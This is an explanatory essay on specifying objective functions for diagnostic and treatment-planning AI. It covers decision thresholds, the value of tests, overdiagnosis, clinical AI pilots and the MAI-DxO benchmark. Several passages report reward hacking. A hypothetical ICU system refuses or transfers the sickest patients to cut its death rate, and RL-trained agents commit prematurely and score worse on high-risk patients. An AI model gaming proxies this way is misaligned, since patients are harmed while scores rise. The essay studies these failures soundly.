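# Why general-purpose health care AI is hard to specify: objective functions for diagnosis and treatment planning

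## What an objective function is, and what a general health care AI would need from one

An objective function is a rule that scores how well an AI system has done. Training adjusts the system to raise its score, and a system that plans ahead picks the actions it predicts will raise the score most. A chess program can be scored with one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss, but medicine has no rule this simple. A general health care AI, which handles diagnosis, testing and treatment across many conditions, has to choose questions and tests, settle on a diagnosis, start a treatment and change it as the patient responds. Before anyone can train or judge such a system, someone must define what counts as doing well, which is hard even for one patient in a single visit.

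### A patient with three possible illnesses

A 62-year-old woman with heart failure arrives at an emergency department with fever, breathlessness and low blood pressure. She may have pneumonia that has led to sepsis, the body's damaging reaction to an infection. She may have a blood clot in the lung, or her heart failure may be getting worse, perhaps because of an infection. Giving fluid through a vein can restore blood pressure in sepsis, but it can harm a patient with heart failure because the weak heart cannot pump the extra volume onward and the fluid backs up into the lungs.

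Clinical guidelines do not remove the difficulty. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes the international sepsis guidelines, long suggested at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about two litres for a 70 kg person. That figure came mainly from observational data, according to the *ESICM 2025 guideline on fluid therapy in adult critically ill patients*, and the right volume varies with the cause of the circulatory failure. The campaign's 2026 revision lets clinicians use repeated assessment instead of a fixed volume to guide fluids, according to ICU Management & Practice (2026). It also covers active fluid removal after the initial resuscitation, according to HealthDay's *Guidelines released for management of sepsis in adults, children*. Giving fluid can therefore become the wrong treatment within a day, even for the same patient with the same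 infection.

### The vocabulary of a decision process

Computer scientists describe such problems as Markov decision processes. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) surveys the medical uses of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The terms of reinforcement learning fit the woman's case well.

Her *state* is everything about her at one moment that affects what happens next, including the infection or the clot, the strength of her heart and the water already in her lungs. An *observation* is any information the system receives, such as a temperature, a laboratory value or her answer to a question. An *action* is anything the system can do, including asking another question, ordering a scan, giving half a litre of fluid, calling a senior doctor or waiting. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the information the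 system has about her so far. The *reward* is the part of the objective that the system receives at one step of care, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over all steps.

Yu and colleagues give the expected discounted return of a policy π, for a patient who starts in state *s*, as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here R(s_t, π(s_t)) is the reward for taking the policy's chosen action in the state at step *t*. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. E is the average over the possible courses of her illness, since the same treatment does not always have the same result. The best policy has the highest value from every starting state. Yu and colleagues stress that the learning system is not given the correct action. It learns only from the reward, so whatever R leaves out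 has no influence on what it learns, unless designers add limits from outside.

Setting the discount factor γ also requires a medical judgement. With one step per day and γ = 0.99, a reward one year away counts for about 2.5% of the same reward today, so the objective would give little weight to kidney damage that appears a year later.

The formula also assumes that the system knows her state, but nobody in the room can directly see whether she has a clot. A partially observed Markov decision process accounts for this uncertainty. The system assigns a probability to each condition she might have, updates the probabilities after every finding, and uses them to choose its actions.

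To illustrate this revision with invented numbers, suppose the system starts at 50% for pneumonia with sepsis, 20% for a clot and 30% for heart failure alone. A chest X-ray then shows a dense patch in one lobe, which appears in 80% of such pneumonias, 10% of clots and 20% of heart failure cases. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching rate gives 0.40, 0.02 and 0.06, and rescaling these to add up to one gives roughly 83%, 4% and 13%. The title of *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) suggests that language models may be poor at this step.

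The reward R depends on the patient's true state, which is hidden, so whoever calculates R also has to infer that state, usually later and from an imperfect record.

### Narrow systems and general ones

Most medical AI avoids nearly all the difficulty of specifying an objective function. Harvard Medical School's *Can Jack-Of-All-Trades AI Reshape Medicine?* describes the usual product as trained for one or two tasks, such as finding signs of breast cancer on mammograms, and contrasts it with generalist models that combine scans, blood results and text to support many kinds of decision. For a program that looks for clots on chest scans, developers collect scans that radiologists have labelled and count how often the program disagrees with the labels. They still have to decide how much worse a missed clot is than a false alarm, and the labels contain mistakes, but they only have to score one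 kind of result, whether a scan shows a clot.

A general system's tasks have no common unit of success. Taking a good history, naming the right disease, choosing a safe drug and knowing when to fetch a doctor are all successes, but medicine has no fixed rule for how much of one makes up for a lack of another. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that puts a probability on each of its options at each decision. Given 546 emergency patients who had one of 12 diseases, it named the right disease 86.5% of the time and took a median of 2.2 seconds, while language-model agents reached between 86.1% and 91.7% but took more than 90 seconds. For the woman with low blood pressure, five more points of accuracy are probably worth a wait of a minute and a half. Staff at a triage desk with a long queue might prefer the faster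 system.

A study in a real clinic runs into the same gap. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, with 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice. Blinded raters found AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and its treatment plans similar in overall quality to those of the primary care doctors, with no significant difference in the appropriateness or safety of the plans. The doctors' plans were more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). Whether AMIE planned as well as the doctors therefore has no answer until someone says what practicality and money are worth. (The doctors had also received AMIE's transcript and its list of diagnoses before the visit, so the comparison of diagnoses is not between two independent judgements.)

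Ueda, Walston and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare*, a review led from Osaka Metropolitan University, that health outcomes such as survival, symptom relief, patient satisfaction and equity cannot fit into one metric without losing important nuance. That seems right, but the designer is still responsible for how the system weighs these outcomes. A system that must either give the fluid or hold it back will trade them against each other at some rate, even if nobody chose that rate.

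### Where an objective enters a language-model system

In the textbook account, a designer writes R once. A medical system built on a language model gets its objective at three points, and different people may control each one.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, an objective that makes no reference to patients. They then train it further with a reward, often for answers that human raters prefer or that meet written criteria.

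A system's objective also depends on the instructions it receives at the time of use. In the Boston study, these instructions provided most of the medical guidance, because Brodeur and colleagues ran AMIE on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, without fine-tuning it for medicine. They adapted the prompts using feedback from clinicians and simulated patients, and organized each conversation into five phases: intake, history taking, diagnostic validation, delivery of the assessment and wrap-up. During validation, the system was supposed to become more confident and distinguish between the remaining diagnoses before sharing any of them. This objective was written in plain English, with no numerical target. The published description of the phases also doesn't mention cost or practicality, the two points on which the doctors did better. That omission may explain the result, though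 the doctors also had the advantage of seeing the patients themselves.

The last is the score people use to judge the system. Brodeur and colleagues used three independent raters per case, searched each patient's chart eight weeks later for the final diagnosis, and gave questionnaires to patients and doctors. Other evaluators often use a rubric, a written checklist of weighted criteria applied by either human reviewers or a second language model. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes both methods. It also describes a dilemma for clinical trials, where the outcomes easiest to attribute to the model tend to be less meaningful than outcomes like death, which many other things affect. For example, evaluators can easily check whether a system put pneumonia on the woman's list, but whether she is alive in three months matters far more and also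 depends on her heart, her care on the ward, and luck.

A rubric can also contain an unstated choice of weights. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) includes a pilot in which AMIE and primary care doctors consulted with patient actors, with automated scoring against a rubric for each case. Doctors who had only audio scored 77.5% on history taking, 37.9% on perception and examination, and 80.0% on reasoning and diagnosis. With video added, the scores were 72.5%, 55.0% and 76.2%. Video scores higher on a plain average of the three, but audio scores higher if examination is given little weight. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the pilot can't show that either format is better.

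Developers also optimize for the score when they build ten versions of a system and keep the one that scores best, even if they never used the score in training.

### Proxies and reward hacking

Agreement with the chart and a high score on a rubric are both *proxies* for health, meaning measurable quantities that a system optimizes in place of what people really want. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated objective while doing badly on the intended one. Ueda and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a hospital system meant to minimize deaths in intensive care might learn to refuse the sickest patients or transfer them out. The woman with the weak heart would be among the first refused or transferred, which would lower the unit's death rate but leave her worse off.

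### What these systems do in 2026, and with what authority

AMIE had very little authority in Boston. Clinic staff first established that none of the patients needed emergency care. Patients then chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched live and could stop the conversation, but never needed to. Neither patients nor doctors saw AMIE's treatment plans, which went into a research file. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%.

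Utah has gone further by allowing an AI system, Doctronic, to renew prescriptions, though not to start a drug or change a dose. The state announced the programme in January, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions. In October a physician still had to approve each renewal, according to a Hungarian news report, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). In the early figures it gives, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases the system asked for more information or checks, which physicians judged justified 69% of the time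 and excessive the rest.

Out of every 100 requests, physicians did not endorse a renewal the system recommended in six or seven and thought the system too careful in nearly nine. The first kind of error may leave a patient on a dangerous drug, while the second leads to an extra phone call. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric rate of agreement with its reviewers before it is supervised less closely. A plain agreement rate would count both errors alike. The office seems aware that companies could have an incentive to pass fewer cases to a human, and it writes its agreements with them so that they gain nothing by doing so.

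Since October 5 another company, Nolla Health, has offered first-time prescriptions in Utah for eight topical acne medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, then reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they go out. From then on, a monthly check covers at least 10%. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objected that AI tools shouldn't practise medicine on their own and doubted that they could meet the standard. A licensed physician remains the prescriber of record, and the Utah Office of AI Policy has excluded emergency care and unstable patients from the pilots, so the woman with three possible illnesses could not take part.

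So far, the AI systems with legal authority have not been the general-purpose ones. Utah's pilots perform narrow tasks with state permission. ChatGPT will discuss almost any illness, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Newsweek that the company's terms rule out using it for diagnosis or treatment, according to Lebanon24's *تشات جي بي تي في مواجهة القضاء... اتهامات بتقديم نصائح طبية خطيرة*. The spokesperson also said that people still turn to it for health information.

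US federal regulators are still looking for a way to evaluate generative AI medical devices. In August the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a non-binding discussion paper. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency considers it impractical to test every input such a device might meet. The agency is instead exploring something closer to the way clinicians qualify, with tests of knowledge, safety and communication followed by evidence from real or realistic practice. Medical schools train students without writing an objective function for them, which is a good argument that a complete objective isn't needed. But students arrive with a lifetime of other aims and restraints, and developers have to supply a substitute for these when they train a model.

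### Whether a system is able, and what it is aiming at

A system can wrongly give the woman two litres of fluid for two different reasons, and the mistake would look the same at the bedside. It may misread the evidence and put the probability of heart failure at 5% when 40% would be right. Or it may get the probabilities right but still choose the fluid because its designers rewarded the wrong thing.

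Suppose the correct probabilities, ignoring the clot, are 60% sepsis and 40% heart failure. Suppose also that two litres would bring her blood pressure to target within an hour 80% of the time in sepsis and 50% of the time in heart failure. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. The other figures below use the same calculation, also with invented inputs.

| Action | Blood pressure on target after one hour | Alive after 90 days |
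|---|---|---|
| Two litres at once | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Half a litre, then reassess | 0.52 | 0.81 |

An AI rewarded for blood pressure chooses the two litres, while one rewarded for survival chooses the half litre. The disease probabilities are the same in both columns, so better diagnosis would not change either choice.

A wrong goal can do more harm in a more capable system. Ueda and colleagues make the general point through what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system's intelligence has no bearing on its goals. Their medical example is a system that aims for 100% diagnostic accuracy, which could put every patient through endless scans and invasive procedures. If the system became better at finding rare diseases, it would have more of them to look for.

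The two kinds of failure are harder to tell apart in practice than in a table, because the reward that shapes a language model's aims also shapes its skills. Misread evidence still calls for better data or a better model, while a wrong aim calls for a different objective. In four cases where Decision2Care was confident and wrong, Bao and colleagues traced each decision to a single imaging report. This kind of audit is good at finding misread evidence, but it could easily pass a system that read every report correctly and gave the two litres because it had learned to raise blood pressure.

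## What a diagnosis and a test are worth

Diagnoses, whether right or wrong, vary in how much they affect patients. Accuracy, the obvious objective for a diagnostic system, doesn't capture this variation because it measures only the share of patients whose disease the system names correctly.

Suppose the woman's chest X-ray was unclear and her findings so far leave a 15% probability of a clot in the lung. A system scored on accuracy should say she has no clot, which will be right for 85 of every 100 patients like her but will miss a clot that could kill in the other 15. Doctors weigh missing a disease differently from treating one that isn't there. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious patch in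 the lung.

A correct diagnosis can also be worth nothing if it doesn't change treatment. For example, a laboratory might identify the exact bacterium behind the woman's pneumonia when she is already taking an antibiotic that kills all the likely ones. ACEP Now's *A rational approach to pulmonary embolism evaluation* repeats a principle from an older article that doctors should reconsider a test if its result would not change what they do next. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea to grade diagnoses, and accepted an imperfect one if the patient's management would stay largely the same. This standard may be slightly too narrow, since a diagnosis can tell a patient what to expect even when no treatment follows. An objective function can give credit for that, but someone has to decide how much.

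### Clots that would never have caused illness

Some correct diagnoses leave patients worse off. *Overdiagnosis* means finding an abnormality that would never have caused symptoms or death. *Time Trends in Pulmonary Embolism in the United States* (Wiener, Schwartz and Woloshin, 2011) looked for it in national records from before and after 1998, when American hospitals began using a CT scan that shows the lung arteries in fine detail. By 2006, recorded cases of lung clots had risen 81%, from 62.1 to 112.3 per 100,000 adults. Deaths changed little, from 12.3 to 11.9 per 100,000. If the extra clots had been dangerous and treatment had worked, deaths should have fallen much further. The presumed complications of anticoagulants, which stop clots from growing but make bleeding more likely, rose by 71%.

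The share of diagnosed patients who died in hospital fell from 12.1% to 7.8%. Diagnosing more harmless clots lowers this share even if treatment saves nobody, so a hospital could easily mistake the fall for better care.

National trends cannot show which patients had the harmless clots. Some of the new cases were probably false alarms, and treatment may have prevented nonfatal illness. Wiener and colleagues estimate that if better detection explains the whole fall in deaths, doctors diagnosed 128 extra patients for every death they avoided. *Computed Tomography Angiography for Detection of Pulmonary Embolism in Western Australia* reports a similar pattern there between 2003 and 2015. Use of the scan rose about fivefold and hospital admissions for clots also rose, but mortality stayed constant.

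Even small clots can be harmful. *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome* describes a study in which doctors withheld anticoagulants from 266 patients who had clots only in small branches of the lung arteries. Within 90 days, 3.1% had another clot, which was more than expected. A placebo-controlled trial in low-risk patients with such clots was still recruiting in 2026, according to its CTIS register entry, *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation for Low-risk Patients with Isolated Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism*. Doctors therefore don't yet know which small clots to treat, but a system rewarded for finding clots would get the same credit for each one.

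### The treatment threshold

In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out how probable a disease must be before treating it does more good than harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives this threshold from four utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is.

| | She has a clot | She has no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U₁ | U₂ |
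| Do not treat | U₃ | U₄ |

The benefit of treatment is what a patient with a clot gains from it, B = U₁ − U₃. The harm is what a patient without a clot loses, H = U₄ − U₂. If the probability of a clot is *p*, treating is better than not treating by pB − (1 − p)H on average. This is above zero whenever

$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

and the fraction on the right is the *treatment threshold*.

The woman's benefit and harm can both be measured in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts for less, though how much less is disputed. Suppose, with all figures illustrative, that anticoagulants gain her 0.20 QALY if she has a clot and lose her 0.02 QALY, through the risk of bleeding, if she does not. Treatment is then better on average when her probability of a clot is above 0.02 / (0.20 + 0.02), or 9.1%. Her probability is 15%,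 so she should get the drug even though she probably has no clot.

A system that only minimizes wrong diagnoses behaves as if treating a healthy patient did as much harm as treating a sick one does good, which puts the treatment threshold at a 50% probability of disease. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) found this assumption in a 2013 European guideline on stable coronary artery disease. The guideline advised against testing patients whose probability of disease was below 15%, and advised diagnosing those above 85% without the usual non-invasive tests. The rationale was that these tests are wrong about 15% of the time, so skipping them would produce fewer wrong diagnoses in both groups. That justifies skipping the tests only if the harm and benefit of treatment are equal, which few cardiologists would probably defend.

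The threshold is very sensitive to its inputs. The lecture *Treatment Thresholds & Value of Information* uses a similar example about lung clots, with a benefit of 0.240 and a harm of 0.008, and gets a threshold of 3.2%. The threshold also depends on patients' preferences. Djulbegovic and colleagues considered people who had already had a clot and were deciding whether to stay on the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. For someone who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot is above 5.9%. Some patients would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the threshold is 0.3%.

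The formula can also go wrong when the definition of the disease overlaps with the outcome. In the rivaroxaban example, a new clot can be both the disease and the event the drug is meant to prevent. Counting it in both the probability and the utilities gives a threshold of 83%, which Djulbegovic and colleagues call implausibly high. They fix this by treating the patient's tendency to form clots as certain and asking how likely the next clot is. A designer writing a reward for a general system could easily make the same mistake, since medical records often define a disease by its complications.

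### What a scan is worth

The *value of information* of a test is the expected improvement in later decisions that it brings, before anyone subtracts its cost. Suppose a CT scan detects 90% of clots (its sensitivity) and is negative in 95% of patients without one (its specificity). Compared with doing nothing, the two options for the woman are worth:

- Treat at once: 0.15 × 0.20 − 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.013 QALY
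- Scan first and treat only if the scan is positive: 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.20 − 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02615 QALY

The value of information is the difference, 0.01315 QALY, or nearly five days in full health. The scan helps because it spares most patients without a clot from a drug they don't need. This adds 0.01615 QALY, but the clots that the scan misses reduce the gain by 0.003 QALY.

The scan is valuable only because it can change the decision. A negative result would lower the woman's probability of a clot from 15% to 1.8%, well below the 9.1% threshold. If her starting probability were 60%, a negative result would lower it only to 13.6%, which is still above the threshold, so she should get the drug whatever the scan showed. In that case, the scan would make the diagnosis more accurate without improving her treatment.

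Suppose the scan costs 1,000 dollars. To compare this with 0.01315 QALY, someone has to put a price on a QALY. At 100,000 dollars per QALY, the information is worth 1,315 dollars and she should have the scan, but at 50,000 dollars it is worth only about 658 dollars and she should not. The break-even price is roughly 76,000 dollars per QALY. At 50,000 dollars, the scan isn't worth its price whatever the patient's starting probability, because the value of information peaks at the treatment threshold, where it is only 773 dollars.

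Better data on the scan would not settle whether to do it. A review of CT imaging, *Thoracic Diseases*, cites a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96% for ordinary CT in detecting lung clots. With these figures the scan is worth about 1,122 dollars at the higher price of a QALY and 561 dollars at the lower one, so the decision at each price stays the same. Two doctors could agree on every medical fact about the woman and still disagree about scanning her. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* notes more generally that a user of decision theory must supply a cost function as well as the probabilities. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues add that a treatment threshold that includes money needs a price for the side effects as well as for the illness that treatment prevents.

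If a designer leaves money out of the objective, the system will order a scan for any expected benefit, however small. Böttcher and Felder subtract both the price of a test and the harm it may do to the patient's health, such as a bowel perforation during a colonoscopy. Nori and colleagues used dollar prices as a stand-in for other burdens, such as invasiveness and waiting time.

Once the scan has a price, doctors need two thresholds for the probability of disease, which Pauker and Kassirer derived in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the *testing threshold*, doctors should neither test nor treat, and above the *test-treatment threshold*, they should treat without testing. With the woman's figures and 100,000 dollars per QALY, the thresholds are 6.1% and 23.1%. *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability* used a testing threshold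 of 1.8%, which would make sense if treatment does more good or the test costs less than these figures assume.

*How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* reports that, among patients scanned for a suspected clot, the share who had one fell from about 25% in the 2000s to about 5% in the most recent trials. By the woman's illustrative figures, a patient with a 25% chance of a clot should get the drug without a scan, and a patient with a 5% chance should get neither.

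### Planning several tests

Most patients have more than one test. Böttcher and Felder combined up to three tests for one disease using simple rules, such as treating if all, any or most of them are positive. Three tests gave 33 protocols. If the tests' errors are independent, the order of the tests within a protocol doesn't affect its accuracy. The order does affect the cost, because an early result can make a later test unnecessary. A good first test is therefore cheap or likely to end the testing. For suspected lung clots, Lee, Zierler and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Diagnostic Strategies*, found that a blood test followed by CT was cost-effective.

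The most informative protocol is not always the best. In Böttcher and Felder's example of bowel cancer, combinations of tests were always more accurate than single tests. But a single stool test costing 19 dollars was the best choice when cancer was unlikely and the benefit of treatment was large compared with its harm.

The result of even a careful comparison of test sequences depends on who the patients are. NEJM Clinician reports a decision analysis of 60 strategies for lung clots, built from four kinds of test. Its surprising conclusion was that doctors would get the best results at the lowest cost by giving up lung imaging. The most important assumption was that only 1.96% of the patients tested had a clot. The woman's probability is more than seven times higher, so the conclusion may not apply to her.

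Calculating the value of each test on its own, ordering the best one if it is worth its price, and then repeating can fail badly, because tests that have no value separately can be useful together. Suppose the scanner is out of order and two other tests are available at 100 dollars each. Each detects 40% of clots and is negative in 90% of patients without one, and their errors are independent. One negative result lowers the woman's probability of a clot from 15% to 10.5%, which is still above the 9.1% threshold for giving the drug. She would get the drug whatever the first test showed, so that test has no value on its own. Two negative results lower her probability to 7.3%, which is below the threshold, so she can go without the drug.

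At 100,000 dollars per QALY, the pair of tests is worth about 297 dollars. It costs about 186 dollars on average, because she needs the second test only if the first is negative. A system that looks only one test ahead would calculate a loss of 100 dollars from either test and order neither.

Designers could try to fix this by rewarding the system whenever a test makes its diagnosis more certain. The system would then order the two cheap tests, but it would also be rewarded for ordering the scan at a starting probability of 60%, where no result should change her treatment.

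The safe alternative is to plan every possible sequence to the end, but the number of plans grows extremely fast. Take one disease, one treatment and tests with only two results. A complete plan says which test to do first, what to do after each result, and when to stop and either treat or not. There are 74 such plans for two tests, 16,430 for three and more than a billion for four. (Böttcher and Felder had only 33 protocols because they considered a few simple rules.)

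More efficient algorithms calculate the value of each state of knowledge once and reuse it, instead of listing every plan. But each test may be positive, negative or not yet done, so 20 tests still give about 3.5 billion states and 40 tests give about 12 quintillion. If a patient can have any combination of 30 conditions, there are also more than a billion possible diagnoses. Planning for real patients is harder still, because their illnesses change while they wait and doctors can repeat a test. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that planning with hidden states is hard in general, and they do not expect anyone to find a fast exact method. A general system therefore has to approximate, and as the two cheap tests show, an approximation can give the wrong decision even when the objective is right.

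### Writing the numbers by hand

Researchers tried to build diagnostic systems on these principles long before language models. In the late 1960s, Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett wrote a program that revised the probabilities of diseases after each finding. It chose the next test by comparing the test's cost with the expected reduction in losses from a wrong diagnosis. Gorry, Kassirer and other kidney specialists published a program for sudden kidney failure in 1973, which covered about a dozen causes. One part asked inexpensive questions, and another used decision analysis to choose among riskier tests and treatments. The specialists supplied the probabilities and utilities from their own judgement.

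Pathfinder, which David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani developed in the 1980s, applied the same approach to more than 60 diseases diagnosed from lymph nodes under the microscope. Nathwani estimated thousands of probabilities for it, and the team also asked how bad it would be for a patient with one disease to receive the diagnosis of another. An accuracy score leaves this information out, although missing a cancer could do far more harm than confusing two harmless conditions.

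The method worked because the problem was narrow. Sixty diseases give 3,540 ways to mistake one for another, and 500 would give almost 250,000. Pathfinder's designers could also assume that a lymph node had only one disease. The woman in the emergency department may have pneumonia and worsening heart failure together, and the harm of missing one depends on how doctors treat the other. Experts would have to estimate utilities for combinations of diseases and treatments, and revise them whenever a new drug changed how harmful a mistake was.

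One expert's utilities would not suit every patient either. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, argues that choosing treatment by a patient's expected utility is essentially intractable in most cases, partly because utility varies from one patient to another. A system might have to ask each patient about their preferences, and he thinks that conversation would be hard to automate rigorously. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that few doctors use even the simple version, the treatment threshold, at the bedside, although charts to help them do so had been available for more than two decades.

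The early programs that covered a wide range of medicine left out utilities. Internist-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, included about 500 diseases after roughly 15 person-years of work. It ranked them by how well they explained the patient's findings and did not account for the harm of a wrong diagnosis.

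## How diagnostic agents behave under different objectives

Language models can list likely diseases without experts entering thousands of probabilities by hand, so researchers can give one model several objectives and compare what it does under each. In one comparison, the tests a model ordered cost more than three times as much under one set of instructions as under another, with no gain in accuracy.

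### A benchmark that charges for tests

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model acting as gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it.

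The gatekeeper also makes up plausible results for tests that don't appear in the published case. An early version answered "Not Available" instead, which showed that the request wasn't leading toward the right diagnosis. Physicians later reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

Another language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, using a rubric that physicians wrote. The pass mark is 4, which allows errors that would hardly change the patient's management. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the model on five, and in four of those they thought the model was too strict.

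A visit costs $300 and covers any number of consecutive questions. Test prices are those a large American health system published in 2023.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

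The AI scores cover all 304 cases, but the physicians saw only the 56 most recent. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56 than on the full set.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions for an existing model. These results used OpenAI's o3 without retraining it. The model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the panel's work for consistency.

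Each row for o3 and MAI-DxO reflects a different objective. When o3 worked alone, its instructions were to ask questions and order tests enough to reach a diagnosis. They didn't mention money, so it behaved much as if tests were free. With a budget, the MAI-DxO panel can see what it has spent and cancel tests after learning their prices. Without a budget, one member still objects to expensive tests, but the panel doesn't keep a total. In the most accurate version, several panels work on the same patient separately and a final panel picks the best diagnosis. The patient has every test that any panel ordered, so this version comes close to pursuing accuracy regardless of cost.

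Some of the savings came from asking better questions rather than from concern about money. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything and got the diagnosis right for $795. A low bill can also be a bad sign. Weaker models often spent less because they considered fewer diseases and never ordered the tests that would have found the right one.

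### Choosing between the versions

To choose among the three versions of MAI-DxO, a hospital would have to decide what a correct diagnosis is worth. Removing the budget adds 2 percentage points of accuracy for an extra $2,339 per case, or about $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Using several panels adds another 3.6 points for another $2,449 per case, or about $68,000 for each additional correct diagnosis.

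The middle version is therefore never the best choice at a fixed price per correct diagnosis. If a correct diagnosis is worth less than about 85,500 dollars, the version with a budget comes out ahead, and if it is worth more, the several panels do. At 100,000 dollars per QALY, 85,500 dollars corresponds to about ten months of full health. A rare cancer that doctors can cure might easily be worth that much, but an incurable disease might not be. (Two percentage points is only about six of the 304 cases, so these break-even prices are rough.)

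The benchmark can't settle the matter because it stops at the diagnosis. It also gives all wrong diagnoses the same score. On the rubric, a 3 means the right kind of disease with a major error, and a 1 means that acting on the diagnosis would probably harm the patient, but the benchmark counts both as incorrect. It therefore discards the information about harm that Pathfinder's designers worked hard to collect.

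All the patients are also seriously ill. None is healthy or has a minor complaint that would pass by itself, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often a system finds disease in people who have none. A developer who tuned a system on these cases would not learn from them that it over-tests healthy people, which could be its most common mistake in an ordinary clinic.

Dollar prices are a poor substitute for the other burdens of testing. This benchmark doesn't count delay, so it treats a three-day wait for a result the same as a one-hour wait, though the difference would matter a great deal to the woman with low blood pressure. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider invasiveness, discomfort and delay separately.

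The comparison with physicians is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. The 21 participants were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and generalists would often refer cases like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source, because the cases are published online. In practice, doctors look things up and ask colleagues. The best participant reached only 41%, and the 19.9% is best read as what generalists can do from memory on unusually hard cases.

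### Training with a reward only at the end

MAI-DxO gets its objective from instructions. Training can instead build an objective into the model itself, which makes the results harder to predict. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) studied this kind of training with three simulated tasks: deciding on a request to renew a medicine, working up chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting the dose of an anticoagulant. In each task, the patient has a hidden condition, and the model can ask about yes-or-no findings before it commits to one action. Because Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best possible policy exactly and compare the model with it.

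The basic reward depends only on the final action and the number of questions:

$$R = U[\mu][a] - 0.03\,n$$

U is the value of action *a* for a patient with hidden condition μ, and *n* is the number of questions. An action with a value of 0.90 scores 0.81 if the model asks three questions first. In training, the model attempts the same case eight times and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring attempts.

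This reward should encourage careful questioning. In the task on chest and abdominal pain, the best policy asks about 3.9 questions and scores 0.161 more than the best single action taken without questions. But training reduced the average number of questions the model asked from 2.5 to 1.8. Its average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285, while its score on high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098. Murphy and Saenz call this premature commitment, meaning the model acts before it has the findings to support its decision.

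For one patient with an abdominal emergency, the best policy asks about four findings, chooses emergency treatment and scores 0.83. In six of 12 attempts, the trained model asked one question, chose ordinary hospital admission and scored 0.17. Each question lowers the score by 0.03. Before that deduction, emergency treatment scores 0.95 for this patient and ordinary admission 0.20, so asking three more questions would have lowered the score by 0.09 but could have gained 0.75.

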